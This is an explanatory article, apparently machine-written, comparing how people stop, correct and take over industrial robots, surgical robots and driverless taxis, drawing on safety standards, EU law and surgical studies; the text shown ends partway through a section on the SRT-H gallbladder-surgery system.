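# Human override and control modes in industrial robots, surgical robots and self-driving vehicles

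## The three machines and the basic terms

Industrial robots, surgical robots and self-driving vehicles do physical work under partial or full automatic control. An industrial robot is a reprogrammable arm that welds, lifts or assembles in a factory. A surgical robot holds or moves instruments during an operation. A self-driving vehicle steers, accelerates and brakes using its own sensors and software. People still do part of the work with all three, whether planning the task, starting the machine, watching it or stopping it when something goes wrong. A control mode is a particular division of the work between person and machine, and an override is a human action that cancels or replaces what the machine is doing. The amount a person can change by overriding differs a good deal between the three and is very small in some arrangements.

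### Three situations

A welding robot works inside a fenced cell, and a worker stands at the fence. The robot's controller moves the arm through a stored program, so nobody needs to follow each weld. The worker's safety depends mainly on separation from the moving arm. According to *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual from the US workplace safety agency OSHA, fences, interlocked gates and sensors such as light curtains keep people away, and in most circumstances the robot automatically goes to a safe state when someone enters. The worker can also press a stop. If nobody intervenes, the robot repeats its program, even if a part sits crooked in its clamp and comes out badly welded. The serious danger is that someone could enter the cell without the robot stopping. In one accident OSHA describes, a worker entered during automatic operation and the arm pinned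 the worker against a post. OSHA lists guarding that let a person in without triggering a stop among the possible causes.

A surgical robot can mill the ends of the thigh bone and shin bone to fit an artificial knee. *THINK surgical TSolution-One (Robodoc) total knee arthroplasty* (Liow, Chin and colleagues, 2017) describes the sequence for one such machine. The surgeon plans the cuts on a CT scan, opens the knee, fixes the leg rigidly to the robot with pins, and records landmarks on the bone so that the software can match the real knee to the scan (a step called registration). The surgeon then activates the robot, which makes all the cuts while the surgeon watches with an override button within reach. A technician from the manufacturer must also be in the room. The robot cannot distinguish one type of tissue from another, so someone must move soft tissue out of the cutter's path or stop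 the cutter. Otherwise, the cutter can injure the patient even while following its plan exactly.

When a driverless taxi comes to a street blocked by a construction crew, software is driving the car. Nobody on board has a driving role, and nobody elsewhere watches the car continuously. If the software cannot settle on a course, it sends a request to a remote employee. Futurism gives the example of whether to abandon a blocked lane. Waymo (2024), the robotaxi company, compares this to phoning a friend and says that the car stays in control of itself while it waits. It also says that the software resolves the vast majority of such situations without help. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) adds that the software may use or reject the answer. The company reports that about 70 remote assistants are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43.

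If no answer comes, the car has to rely on its sensors or wait. A commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society discusses a December power outage in which stalled robotaxis blocked one another. It quotes Waymo's explanation that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but that a spike in requests for confirmation created a backlog and delayed some answers.

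### The terms

Calling the knee robot "autonomous" doesn't rule out control by a surgeon. The FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, cleared it as a tool that works "under the direction of the surgeon". *Bone Cuts Accuracy of a System for Total Knee Arthroplasty* describes the same machine as an arm that makes the bone cuts autonomously. Both descriptions are accurate because the surgeon chooses the cuts in advance and the robot moves the cutter.

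A *control mode* is a defined arrangement of who or what moves the machine, who watches it, and which commands it accepts. ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), a draft revision of the international list of robotics terms, uses "operating mode" for nearly the same idea and defines it by how and how much the operator intervenes. One machine usually has several modes. Factory robots often have a physical key switch for choosing the mode, and ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025 Robots and Robotic Devices Safety* explains that each switch position should allow only one mode.

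An *override* is any human action that cancels or replaces what the machine is doing, whether by stopping it, correcting it or taking over. Engineers also speak of a machine overriding a person. In the ISO draft's "semi-autonomous mode", a person's steering can override the program, and the program can override the person to avoid a collision. Under the definition used here, only the person's steering is an override. Advice from Waymo's remote staff is not an override, because the software may discard it.

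A *takeover* is an override in which a person assumes control and continues the task. Some cars that drive themselves only part of the time issue a *takeover request*, a signal that a person must assume control within a given time. The *fallback* is the person or system that must bring the machine to safety when normal operation cannot continue. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018), from the engineering society SAE International, uses the word for the response itself. It also distinguishes the ability to perform a task from the ability to reach safety when the task fails, a distinction that applies well beyond cars. A system may have one ability without the other. For example, a car may drive itself through a traffic jam but still need a person when a sensor fails. Connected Automated Driving's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025) defines that person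 as someone who is qualified and able to drive, and receptive to both the system's requests and evident failures. (DDT is the "dynamic driving task", the moment-to-moment work of driving.) The fallback-ready user becomes the driver on taking over.

*Teleoperation* is continuous control of a machine's movements by a person at a separate console, nearby or far away. ISO's examples include bomb disposal, underwater inspection and surgery. A surgeon who steers instruments from a console is teleoperating even if the patient is in the same room. *Remote assistance* is advice or permission given from a distance to a vehicle that keeps driving itself. Waymo's assistants do this, so they are not teleoperating, even though Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) places some of them 8,500 miles away in the Philippines.

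Three further terms describe how person and machine divide a task, and knee surgery provides examples of all three. Under *supervisory control*, a person sets goals, watches and intervenes while the machine carries out the movements, as the surgeon does during milling. Under *traded control*, person and machine control the same task in turn, as when the surgeon abandons the robot partway and finishes with conventional instruments. Under *shared control*, both act on the task at the same time. *A Perspective on Robotic Assistance for Knee Arthroplasty* describes "semiactive" robots of this kind, where the surgeon moves the cutter by hand and the robot restricts the volume in which it can cut. The driverless taxi fits none of the three terms well, because its remote staff do not watch it, take turns driving it or drive it jointly with the machine. This is one reason why public arguments about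 whether such cars have "human oversight" so often fail to make progress.

### Stopping, correcting and taking over

"Override" covers three acts that demand very different things of a person.

Stopping the machine demands the least of a person, who has to notice that something is wrong and reach a button but does not need to know how to weld or cut bone. Factory vocabulary is built around stopping. ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), the edition in force, defines the operator as the person "designated to start, monitor and stop the intended operation". The definition does not mention continuing the work by hand.

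Correcting means changing part of what happens while the machine continues. A surgeon who holds a tendon aside corrects the situation without commanding the robot. Whether the surgeon can also correct the robot's plan has depended on the machine. According to *New Technologies in Knee Arthroplasty*, surgeons who use autonomous systems have a switch to stop the procedure or adjust the plan, but Liow and colleagues listed changes to the plan among the improvements their machine still needed. The newer system in *Does Resident Rotation Affect the Learning Curve of Active Robotic TKA?* (TKA is total knee arthroplasty, or knee replacement) let the surgeon mill to a plan revised during the operation, though the surgeon still kept watch to protect the soft tissue. Correcting takes more understanding than stopping, because the person must know what the machine will do with the altered input.

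Taking over demands the most of the operator, who needs the skill and equipment to do the task and an accurate picture of how far the machine has got. *Robotic systems in total knee arthroplasty* says that a surgeon who uses a robot must also be fully qualified in traditional surgery. *Mid-to Long-Term Survival of Total Knee Arthroplasty in Hemophilic Arthropathy* reports ten robot operations that surgeons switched to the conventional technique, six because registration failed on severely deformed bone and four because of problems with the patellar tendon during milling. A surgeon who takes over during milling has to continue with a bone that is already partly cut.

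It is unclear how often surgeons abandon the robot. Liow and colleagues did so in 10% of their own cases and cite a rate of up to 22% from a 2011 study by Chun and colleagues. However, *Complications and downsides of the robotic total knee arthroplasty* summarises that study as 22 abandoned operations out of 62, which would be 35%. Ten of the 22 were abandoned after milling had begun. Taking over from the robot can also cause harm. Liow and colleagues attribute early repeat surgery in 3.2% of their patients to technical errors that followed abandonment, and describe one patient whose shin component sat too far to the side. Their percentages would fit a group of about thirty, so that patient may account for the whole 3.2%. Even so, the case shows that a competent person who takes over a task is not in the same position as if they had done it alone from the start.

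People almost never take over from a factory robot in this sense. When the robot stops, a worker clears the fault and restarts the program rather than finishing the welding by hand. The SAE vocabulary allows for a conventional or remote driver to operate a driverless car temporarily, for example after a system failure, but Waymo states that its service does not rely on remote drivers.

### What a stop leads to

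Stopping a robot on a factory floor is usually safe. The arm stands still, production waits, and a worker outside the fence is no worse off. But a stop does not free someone whom the arm has already pinned, and a gripper that opens when the machine stops drops its load. IBF Solutions explains that the 2025 robot standards therefore call for a normal stop that does not release the load unintentionally. Restarting can also be more dangerous than stopping. OSHA describes a service worker who cleaned the reflector of a light sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. Once the reflector was clean, the sensor signalled the robot to resume its path, and the arm struck the worker.

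The *minimal risk condition* is the stable state, usually a stop, that a self-driving vehicle should reach when it cannot continue its trip. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) repeats SAE's statement that the condition's purpose is to reduce the risk of a crash. That purpose leaves out other harms a stopped car can cause by blocking the road. Axios reports that in Austin in March 2026, a Waymo car picking up a passenger near a mass shooting blocked an ambulance on its way to the scene. A stopped car can also box in another car, and may have to move before the other can.

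Stopping a surgical robot protects the patient from the cutter but leaves them under anaesthetic with an open knee. Time then matters on a scale of minutes. Longer operations correlate with more infections, and Liow and colleagues cite 127 minutes as a critical duration for a knee replacement. Their own robot cases averaged 91 minutes. Restarting may also take work. *Evidence for robots* lists stoppages among the technical complications of an earlier hip-milling robot, after which the surgeon had to repeat the registration. Someone must finish the operation in any case. *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* covers 521 reports to the FDA from 2017 to 2021. Of these, 28% mention a delay, averaging about 18 minutes, and 13% mention a switch to manual technique. None mentions a cancelled operation.

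The three machines differ mainly in whether anyone depends on the task being finished and whether anyone else needs the space where the machine has halted. Neither is normally true of a welding robot. A patient depends on the surgical robot's task being finished, and other road users need the space where a self-driving vehicle has halted.

| | Fenced welding robot | Bone-milling robot | Driverless taxi |
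|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Closed cell with known parts and a fixed program | Operating theatre; leg pinned to the robot, soft tissue near the cutter | Open street with traffic, roadworks and emergencies |
| Time available | Automatic stop acts without waiting for a person; little urgency afterwards | Moments to protect tissue during milling; minutes after a stop | Moments for hazards, which the software must handle; longer for remote advice |
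| What a stop leads to | Lost production; usually no injury | Open wound, longer anaesthesia, perhaps a partly cut bone | A stationary obstacle, possibly in the way of an ambulance |
| Who is the fallback | The safety controls, then a worker who clears the fault | The surgeon | The driving software |

### The kinds of evidence

Design documents and rules show only what role a person is meant to have. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), for example, still classifies someone who ignores the road while cruise control is on as the driver. Theoretical argument can show that people are unlikely to manage what an arrangement requires of them, but not how often they fail. Controlled experiments measure how quickly and how well people respond, usually with volunteers who know they are in a study. Records of machines in use come from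 real work, but they depend on who reports and on what counts as an event. The 13% above is a share of adverse-event reports and gives no rate for hip operations, because nobody files a report when all goes well. Accident investigations can reconstruct one failure almost second by second, but they cannot show how many times the same override worked, because successful takeovers are rarely investigated.

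## Industrial robots: programmed operation, manual modes and stops

The rules for programmed robots come mostly from ISO 10218, an international safety standard in two parts. Part 1 applies to the company that builds the arm, and Part 2 to the integrator, the firm that combines the arm with a gripper, conveyors and fences to make a working cell. New editions of both came out in 2025. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the new Part 1, covers only workplaces that are closed to the public and where the people near the robot are working adults. OSHA's guidance covers the same machines in plainer language but is still based on the American version of the 2011 edition.

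### Teaching the robot and leaving the cell

A programmer usually teaches the robot with a teach pendant, a portable control unit connected to the robot's controller. The programmer builds a path by moving the arm to successive positions and storing each one, adding commands for the torch or gripper where needed. After running the path slowly and correcting any inaccurate points, the programmer leaves the cell, closes the gate and starts automatic operation from outside.

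Much of this work happens within reach of the arm, because workers can't judge from the fence whether a gripper lines up with a part. OSHA describes a common mistake in which a worker tells the robot to move left and it moves to the worker's right, for instance because the arm hangs from overhead. Swedish and Japanese studies that OSHA cites found that many robot accidents happen during setup, programming and maintenance, when people have a reason to be inside the fence.

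OSHA's rule is that the operator should never have access to the hazards while the robot runs automatically. The rule doesn't rely on the operator's reactions because they can be too slow. If an arm moves at 2 metres per second and a person needs one second to notice a problem and press a button, the arm travels two metres before it begins to brake. The person may also not know what the arm will do next, since programs can contain movements that occur rarely, and one program can call another with different speeds. A light curtain works without predicting the arm's movements and reacts in a small fraction of a second.

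Workers rarely take over from the robot, partly because moving the arm with a pendant is far too slow and clumsy to produce a good weld. In ordinary factory work, the closest they come to this is switching to manual mode to steer the arm out of a jam.

### The modes and the enabling device

The key switch that selects the mode should lock in each position, though ANSI notes that an access code can replace the switch. The lock is meant to prevent a colleague from switching to automatic while a programmer is beside the arm, which would remove the protections for people inside the cell.

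In *automatic mode* the robot runs its program at full speed with all safeguards active. A person may start, watch and stop the robot, but does not guide its movements.

In *manual reduced-speed mode*, often labelled T1 or "teach", the robot moves only at the programmer's command and at no more than 250 millimetres per second. The limit gives the programmer time to step away. If the programmer takes one second to react, the arm travels at most 25 centimetres, compared with two metres at a speed of two metres per second.

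*Manual high-speed mode* lifts that limit so that a programmer can check a finished program at working speed. Some faults appear only at high speed, such as a part slipping from the gripper in a fast turn. The 2011 edition of Part 1 required a separate, deliberate act to select this mode, and the robot had to begin at 250 millimetres per second before the programmer could raise the speed. Anyone standing in the cell during such a test has much less time to react than in the slow mode, and depends much more on distance and on the switch in their hand.

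That switch is the *enabling device*, which is usually built into the pendant. It has three positions, and the robot can move only while the programmer holds it in the middle one. Letting go or squeezing hard stops the robot. Both are necessary because someone who trips, faints or jumps back is likely to release the switch, while someone who is frightened, or whose hand the arm has caught against a post, may clench it. With a two-position switch, a clenched hand would keep the robot running. After a hard squeeze, the programmer must release the switch completely before it will permit motion again, so relaxing the hand through the middle position doesn't restart the arm.

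The enabling device only permits motion, and the programmer still has to press a separate control to move the arm. OSHA notes that integrators can connect the device to other equipment in the cell, so that a conveyor or clamp stops along with the robot. OSHA also describes *single point of control*, which means that while one source, such as the pendant, controls starting the robot, nobody can start it from anywhere else. This protects a person by preventing others from intervening, which is unusual for a safety feature, but it must not block their stop buttons.

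Manual mode gives a person authority over the robot because the robot moves only while that person continuously allows it to. This is possible only because the robot moves slowly and production has stopped.

### Stops and restarts

An arm can come to rest in several ways, and IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts them into three categories:

- A *category 0* stop cuts power to the motors immediately. Brakes and friction bring the arm to rest, and it may leave its programmed path on the way.
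- A *category 1* stop keeps the power on while the controller brakes the arm, then cuts it once the arm has stopped.
- A *category 2* stop also brakes the arm under control, but leaves the power on afterwards.

Category 0 depends on the fewest working parts, which is useful when the controller itself may be faulty. Category 1 is gentler on the machine and more predictable, but it relies on the controller to brake properly. An emergency stop must be Category 0 or 1, so it always ends with the power off. Category 2 suits brief pauses because it allows a quicker restart and, according to OSHA, causes less wear on the switching hardware.

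The reason for a stop is separate from its category. ISO has separate clauses for emergency, protective and normal stops. A person triggers an emergency stop by pressing a button, which makes it an override. Safeguards trigger a protective stop, for example when somebody breaks a light beam, possibly without intending to stop anything. A normal stop ends or pauses work.

Restarting needs a deliberate act because the condition that stopped the robot can disappear while the danger remains. If a worker walks through a light curtain and bends down behind a workpiece, the beam is clear again but the worker is inside the cell. If a clear beam were enough to restart the robot, the arm would start moving with the worker beside it. Something similar happened to the service worker who cleaned a sensor's reflector. The usual remedy is a restart interlock. Someone has to check that the cell is empty,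 press a reset control from where they can see the cell, and then give a separate start command. Pulling out an emergency-stop button should likewise allow a restart without starting the robot.

OSHA describes one exception, in which a robot in a monitored stop may resume without a button press if sensors continuously monitor the whole space and confirm that everyone has left. Safety then depends on the sensors' coverage instead of a person's check that the cell is empty, so a light curtain that monitors only the entrance isn't enough.

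After a stop, rescuers may need to push the arm off someone it has trapped, so Part 1 includes requirements for moving a robot without drive power. Rescuers need a brake-release control or enough strength to move the arm, and someone who knows which way it will drop.

### When people and robots share a space

Some jobs need a person and a robot at the same workstation. ISO published a technical specification for this, ISO/TS 15066, in 2016, and has now moved most of its content into Part 2. The new edition of Part 1 no longer uses the phrase "collaborative robot" because, in ISO's view, only a complete application can be collaborative. A weak, slow arm with rounded edges may be harmless by itself but dangerous with a knife attached. The industry still uses the shorthand "cobots". A market forecast in *International Robotic Safety Conference 2025* puts them at just under 10% of industrial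 robot shipments in 2025 and 16% by 2030.

*Hand guiding* gives the person the most control. The worker steers the arm by hand while holding down a control that allows it to move, and the robot bears the weight. In OSHA's example, a worker guides a robot to pick up a heavy box and place it on a truck. This is shared control and a clear case of augmentation, since the worker decides where the box should go while using the robot for strength the worker lacks.

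*Monitored standstill* lets a person approach the arm while it is stopped but still powered, for instance to load a part into its gripper. The controller checks that the arm stays still and triggers an immediate stop if it moves. OSHA says that this method must not be used alone, only as a supplement to the others.

*Speed and separation monitoring* keeps the arm moving as long as people are far enough away. Sensors measure the distance, and the robot slows or stops when somebody comes too close. ISO/TS 15066 gives the minimum distance as a sum:

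S = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

In the example below, a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres per second, the speed that the specification assumes when nothing measures how fast people are moving. The robot moves towards the person at 1.0 metre per second. The system takes 0.1 seconds to detect the person and begin braking, and the arm takes another 0.3 seconds to stop. The robot's speed and these two times are illustrative.

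| Term | Meaning | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sh | How far the person walks before the arm has stopped | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
| Sr | How far the arm travels before it begins to brake | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
| Ss | How far the arm travels while braking at a steady rate | ½ × 1.0 × 0.3 | 0.15 m |
| C | How far a body part can reach into the monitored area before the sensor registers it | assumed | 0.20 m |
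| Zd | Error in the measured position of the person | assumed | 0.10 m |
| Zr | Error in the position of the robot | assumed | 0.01 m |
| S | Minimum separation | sum | 1.20 m |

The person's walking accounts for more than half of the distance. Slowing the arm helps mainly because it then stops sooner, which leaves the person less time to approach. With the same braking strength, an arm moving at 0.25 metres per second stops in 0.075 seconds, and the required distance falls to about 0.62 metres. If detection in the original example took 0.2 seconds instead of 0.1, the minimum distance would rise by 26 centimetres, because the person and the arm would both keep moving for the extra tenth of a second. The value of C also depends heavily on the sensor. A scanner that detects ankles near the floor will miss an outstretched arm, so C must allow for the arm's length.

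*Power and force limiting* permits contact while the robot moves, if the contact is mild enough. OSHA distinguishes between transient contact, where the arm bumps a body part that can move away, and quasi-static contact, where it presses a body part against something fixed. A trapped hand cannot recoil, so the same push is more serious. The limits vary by body region and aim to prevent pain as well as injury, and designers must keep the robot away from the face, temples and throat. Integrators have to measure the forces and pressures in the actual application and compare them with the limits. To stay within them, the robot often has to run well below its maximum speed and load.

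The 2025 edition also puts very weak robots in a separate category, Class I. IBF Solutions explains that these robots, which present no significant hazard on a reasonable assessment, have lower reliability requirements for their safety controls. The vast majority of industrial robots fall into Class II. Part 1 includes a test for the maximum force of a Class I arm, so the classification doesn't depend only on the manufacturer's description.

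Integrators can combine these methods so that a robot runs fast while nobody is near, slows down as a worker approaches and relies on force limits if they touch. Workers in such a cell often change the robot's behaviour by moving around, but rarely give it commands.

### Robots that run on a learned policy

A learned policy is control software trained to turn camera images and other sensor readings into movements, instead of following a stored path. OSHA describes a programmed robot's movements as predictable as long as the workpiece and surroundings stay constant. Movements produced by a learned policy are harder to predict. If a part is in an unfamiliar position, the robot may take a path that nobody in the factory has seen, so workers who have watched a hundred cycles still can't be sure how it will move in the next one.

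The stop can remain as dependable as before if it doesn't pass through the policy. A separate safety controller can cut the power, cap the speed and keep the arm within a set volume whatever movement the policy produces. The separation calculation becomes more conservative, though, because an integrator who can't tell where the arm will move has to assume it could move towards the person at the highest speed the safety controller permits. The robot then has to keep a larger distance from the person or move more slowly.

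Using a learned policy instead of a stored program makes a robot's movements harder to correct, more than it makes the robot harder to stop. A programmer who finds one bad point in a stored path can teach that point again. A learned policy usually has no such point to edit, so fixing the error may require retraining the policy and then retesting movements that previously worked.

Machine learning can also perform the safety function itself. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) gives the example of a vision system that detects humans. If that system fails to recognise a person, nothing triggers the stop, so the separation formula gives no protection. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* describes a hypothetical forklift whose automatic brake fails to detect a colleague, so the driver has to brake instead. In an unfenced robot cell,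 there may be nobody in a position to stop the machine as the driver does.

### What EU law requires

The EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) will replace the 2006 Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. Some older documents give 14 January, but IBF Solutions shows that a correction later changed the date. Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026) notes that there is no transition period.

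Annex III of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) sets requirements for control systems, covering starting; normal, operational and emergency stops; the choice of operating mode; and the loss of power or a network connection. Much of this matches existing factory practice. For example, a machine must generally start only when somebody deliberately operates a control, and the selected mode must take priority over every other command except the emergency stop.

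The newer provisions cover machines whose behaviour develops through machine learning. Such a machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct it at all times so that it remains safe. The second requirement is close to a legal right of override, but it does not specify who makes the correction or how quickly. According to Gowling WLG, an independent body must also certify any machine-learning system with self-evolving behaviour that performs a safety function. It is unclear whether a policy that the manufacturer trains once and then freezes still counts as "self-evolving".

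In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* took machinery out of the AI Act's full regime for high-risk systems. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028, under an article reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. Until then, manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act to show that their machines comply.

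Social Europe objects that this leaves workers without equivalent AI-specific rules for about two years, and that voluntary standards can't create protections that the law doesn't contain. EUROGIP says the general safety requirements still apply in full during that time. These points can both be true. A machine whose vision system overlooks people is still unsafe under the general rules. But the AI Act has specific duties on matters such as data governance and quality management, and a worker who wants to know why the system overlooked someone would be in a stronger position with those duties in force.

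IBF Solutions reports that industry has asked to delay some requirements on control-system reliability and protection against tampering until December 2027, and those on AI by at least 24 months. The July amendment to the Machinery Regulation contains no general postponement of this kind.

### Robots that fall when the power is cut

Emergency stops on a conventional arm rely on its bolted base and on brakes that hold its joints when the power goes off. A two-legged robot has to keep adjusting its joints to stay upright, so a category 0 stop may make it fall. A robot 1.7 metres tall that topples stiffly can strike someone about 1.7 metres from its feet, which is further than the separation distance in the example above. Outstretched arms or a box in its hands can extend that reach.

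The other stop categories only partly solve the problem. The robot could crouch or sit down under power and then switch off, much as in a category 1 stop. That takes time and requires a working balance system, but a fault in that system may be the reason for stopping. The robot could also stay standing under power, as in a category 2 stop. But a humanoid that somebody bumps may have to take a step to avoid falling, so "standstill" can't mean that nothing moves. If the safety controller cut the power at the first movement, the robot would fall.

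Existing standards don't fully cover humanoid robots. BSI explains that ISO 10218 leaves out the risks of mobility and that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance actively. Prather's *The Future of Humanoid Standards* similarly criticizes rules designed for static, isolated machines. *International Robotic Safety Conference 2025* notes that companies that deploy humanoids have to bear the risk of injury and damage from falls themselves.

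A new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill the gap. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* lists it as a committee draft that was still under expert consultation in June 2026. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, from Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the work, says development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would end in mid-2028 if the work stays on schedule. DIN, the German standards body, lists a parallel European project that began in January 2026.

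The draft covers workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it leaves out homes. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel are controlled solely by an operator. It therefore would not cover a humanoid that a person steers by remote control, even though that robot would fall just as hard if it lost power. A separate second part will cover how to integrate such robots into a workplace.

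The Machinery Regulation will apply to many of these machines well before the standard is ready. The Regulation (Council of the EU, 2023) requires machines that present risks from lifting to remain stable in service, including during foreseeable component failures. It also forbids designs in which a load could fall freely when the power supply fails. A humanoid that moves boxes from the floor to a shelf seems to meet the Regulation's definition of lifting, and one that collapses without power would probably fail both requirements.

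Where remote supervision is relevant to autonomous mobile machinery, the Regulation also allows a supervisor to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state, but only with a view of the machine and its working area. The emphasis is still on stopping, as in factories, but the supervisor has a limited power to move the machine somewhere safe first, which could matter more for a humanoid than the stop button.

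## Surgical robots: from direct control to supervised automation

Fences and light curtains keep factory workers away from a robot arm, but a surgical robot has to cut or hold the patient, whose safety therefore depends on who directs the instrument and how quickly somebody can stop it. The surgeon may move the instruments from a console, hold the cutter while the robot keeps it within a boundary, or approve a plan that the robot carries out. In laboratories, researchers also supervise robots that plan their own movements.

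### Moving the instruments from a console

The best-known surgical robot is the da Vinci, from the US company Intuitive Surgical. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (Nagy and Haidegger, 2022) reports that surgeons have performed over 10 million procedures with it. The surgeon sits at a console away from the patient, looks into a stereo viewer and moves two hand controllers. The robot's arms at the operating table copy these movements with instruments that enter the body through small incisions.

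The robot performs no task automatically, as Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*. Its software does alter the surgeon's movements, for example by scaling them down. At a ratio of three to one, the instrument tip moves one centimetre when the surgeon's hand moves three.

The instruments follow the surgeon's hands only under certain conditions. A sensor in the console detects whether the surgeon's head is against the viewer, and according to the documentation of the dVRK, a research version of the robot, the system by default allows teleoperation only when it is. Intuitive Surgical's *da Vinci Si* (2014), a draft manual for an older model, adds that the surgeon can't enter "following mode" while the team is still calibrating the camera. The head sensor works rather like the enabling device on a teach pendant, since the arms move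 only while a person is in position to control them. But it can't detect whether the surgeon is paying attention, and a surgeon looking into the viewer can still overlook an instrument outside the picture.

Pressing the clutch disconnects the hand controllers from the instruments. The surgeon can return both hands to a comfortable position and reconnect, much as a person lifts a computer mouse at the edge of a desk. *Surgeon Console*, an anonymous guide, also lists pedals for switching between arms and moving the camera. The same hand movement may therefore move an instrument, the camera or nothing, which makes mode confusion possible. The Si's touchscreen displays an icon when a controller is clutched.

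Staff at the operating table can draw lines on the touchscreen that appear in the surgeon's view. The surgeon can erase the lines but can't stop them from appearing. Intuitive Surgical warns against using the drawings to mark where to cut. The drawings are advice, like the answers a robotaxi receives from its remote assistants, and the surgeon may ignore them.

A red button stops the robot. Intuitive Surgical says the instruments and camera then stay in their last commanded position, and a closed gripper stays closed, although it may hold less firmly. Staying closed matters because the gripper may be holding tissue that would bleed or fall back if released. If nothing else is wrong, someone can press "Recover" on a screen to continue the operation.

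A separate button on the back of the patient cart, which carries the arms, cuts all power to the cart. The team then has to restart the system, and during an operation they must take every instrument out of the patient first. The surgeon also loses the video in the viewer for a while. An emergency stop on a factory robot normally ends with the power being cut, but on this robot cutting the power is more disruptive than pressing the red button, so staff have good reason to try the red button first.

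To convert to open surgery, the surgeon uses the console to open the grippers if it still works. Otherwise, someone at the table first presses the emergency stop, because an instrument on a working system could move unexpectedly, and then opens the grippers with a release tool. The staff then remove the instruments and camera, disconnect the tubes that held them, and move the arms away. If the system has lost all power, they may have to push the arms aside by force. The backup battery is only for getting the equipment safely out of the patient.

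A surgeon at the console moves the instruments throughout the operation, so they should understand its progress better than someone who has only been watching. However, they can't immediately convert to operating by hand, because the console is outside the sterile area and the equipment is in the way. Intuitive's *Important safety information* warns that conversion could mean a longer operation, more time under anaesthesia and more complications.

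### Holding the cutter inside a boundary

Mako, a robot from the US company Stryker, helps surgeons replace hips and knees. CT planning and registration come first, as with the bone-milling robot. The surgeon then holds the tool at the end of the robot's arm and moves it by hand. The arm moves easily inside the planned region and pushes back at its edge, which makes this shared control.

The surgeon can easily stop cutting by releasing the trigger or lifting the tool away, without having to leave a console or take time to work out what the robot has been doing. Cutting outside the boundary is harder, even when there is a good reason, such as diseased bone that the scan didn't show clearly. The surgeon has to change the plan or put the robot aside and use an ordinary saw.

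The boundary is also only as accurate as the registration. If the registration is off by two millimetres, the arm resists just as firmly, but two millimetres from the right place. The surgeon still has to check the bone and protect any ligament within reach of the blade.

The TMINI, a smaller machine from Think Surgical, shares control differently. The surgeon brings a motorised handheld tool to the bone, and its motors make the fine corrections. Lee and colleagues quote the company's description that it "automatically compensates for surgeon hand movement." A surgeon using Mako feels the robot's contribution as resistance, whereas the TMINI can make corrections without the surgeon having to push against anything, which may make a wrong correction harder to notice.

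### Approving a plan that the robot carries out

The TSolution One, also from Think Surgical, is the bone-milling robot that Liow and colleagues described. It makes the approved cuts while the surgeon watches.

AquaBeam, from Procept BioRobotics, removes excess prostate tissue with a waterjet. The surgeon uses ultrasound and a camera in the urinary tract to map the tissue to remove, and the robot then moves the jet according to the map. Unlike a leg bone pinned to a robot, prostate tissue is soft and can shift, so the jet can miss its target even if the map was accurate at the start.

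With both machines, the surgeon has the most influence before cutting starts, when a planned cut can easily be changed on a screen. Once the robot is cutting, the surgeon can stop it but can't restore the bone or prostate tissue it has already removed. Lee and colleagues note that this kind of robot limits risk by requiring the surgeon to review and decide on the automated actions. That works only if the surgeon notices a bad plan, and surgeons sometimes accept wrong advice from software.

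### Robots that choose their own movements

In an interview reproduced in TagTeam's *Experimental surgery performed by AI-driven surgical robot*, Ji Woong Kim, who led the work on the newest of these systems, compared most earlier attempts at automated surgery to robot arms that weld cars. In those earlier systems, a program told the robot exactly how to move. This is difficult with soft tissue, which stretches when an instrument touches it and differs between patients.

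The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), developed under Axel Krieger at Johns Hopkins University, was an important step beyond fixed programs. In 2022 it operated on a live pig through small incisions. *ArthroCut* (2026) says STAR's task was to rejoin the small bowel, and that it recovered from disturbances as it worked. STAR used fluorescent markers and a special endoscope to plan its stitches on a three-dimensional image of the tissue. *Johns Hopkins teaches robot to perform a gallbladder removal* (Hernández Dalas, 2025) reports that it also needed a highly controlled setting and followed a rigid surgical plan.

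In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead trained a control system for da Vinci arms on recordings of people operating them. The system is called the Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer (SRT-H). *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports about 17 hours of recordings, covering 34 samples of pig tissue. The task was to clip and cut the duct and artery that connect to the gallbladder, which is one part of gallbladder removal.

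The system has two learned policies that work in sequence:

1. Every three seconds, the high-level policy takes the five latest endoscope images and produces an instruction for the next step, such as "grab gallbladder". It also produces a possible correction, such as "move right arm to the right", and a flag that indicates whether the correction is needed.
2. If the flag is on, the system passes on the correction. Otherwise, it passes on the instruction for the next step.
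3. The low-level policy combines that instruction with images from the endoscope and two cameras on the robot's wrists, and generates roughly the next two seconds of arm movement.

The researchers also trained the system to recover from mistakes. They deliberately put the arms in bad positions, such as those that follow a missed grasp, and recorded how to get out of them. A video on the project's website, *SRT-H* (2025), shows the clip applier moving to clip both tubes at once until the high-level policy issues a correction to clip only one.

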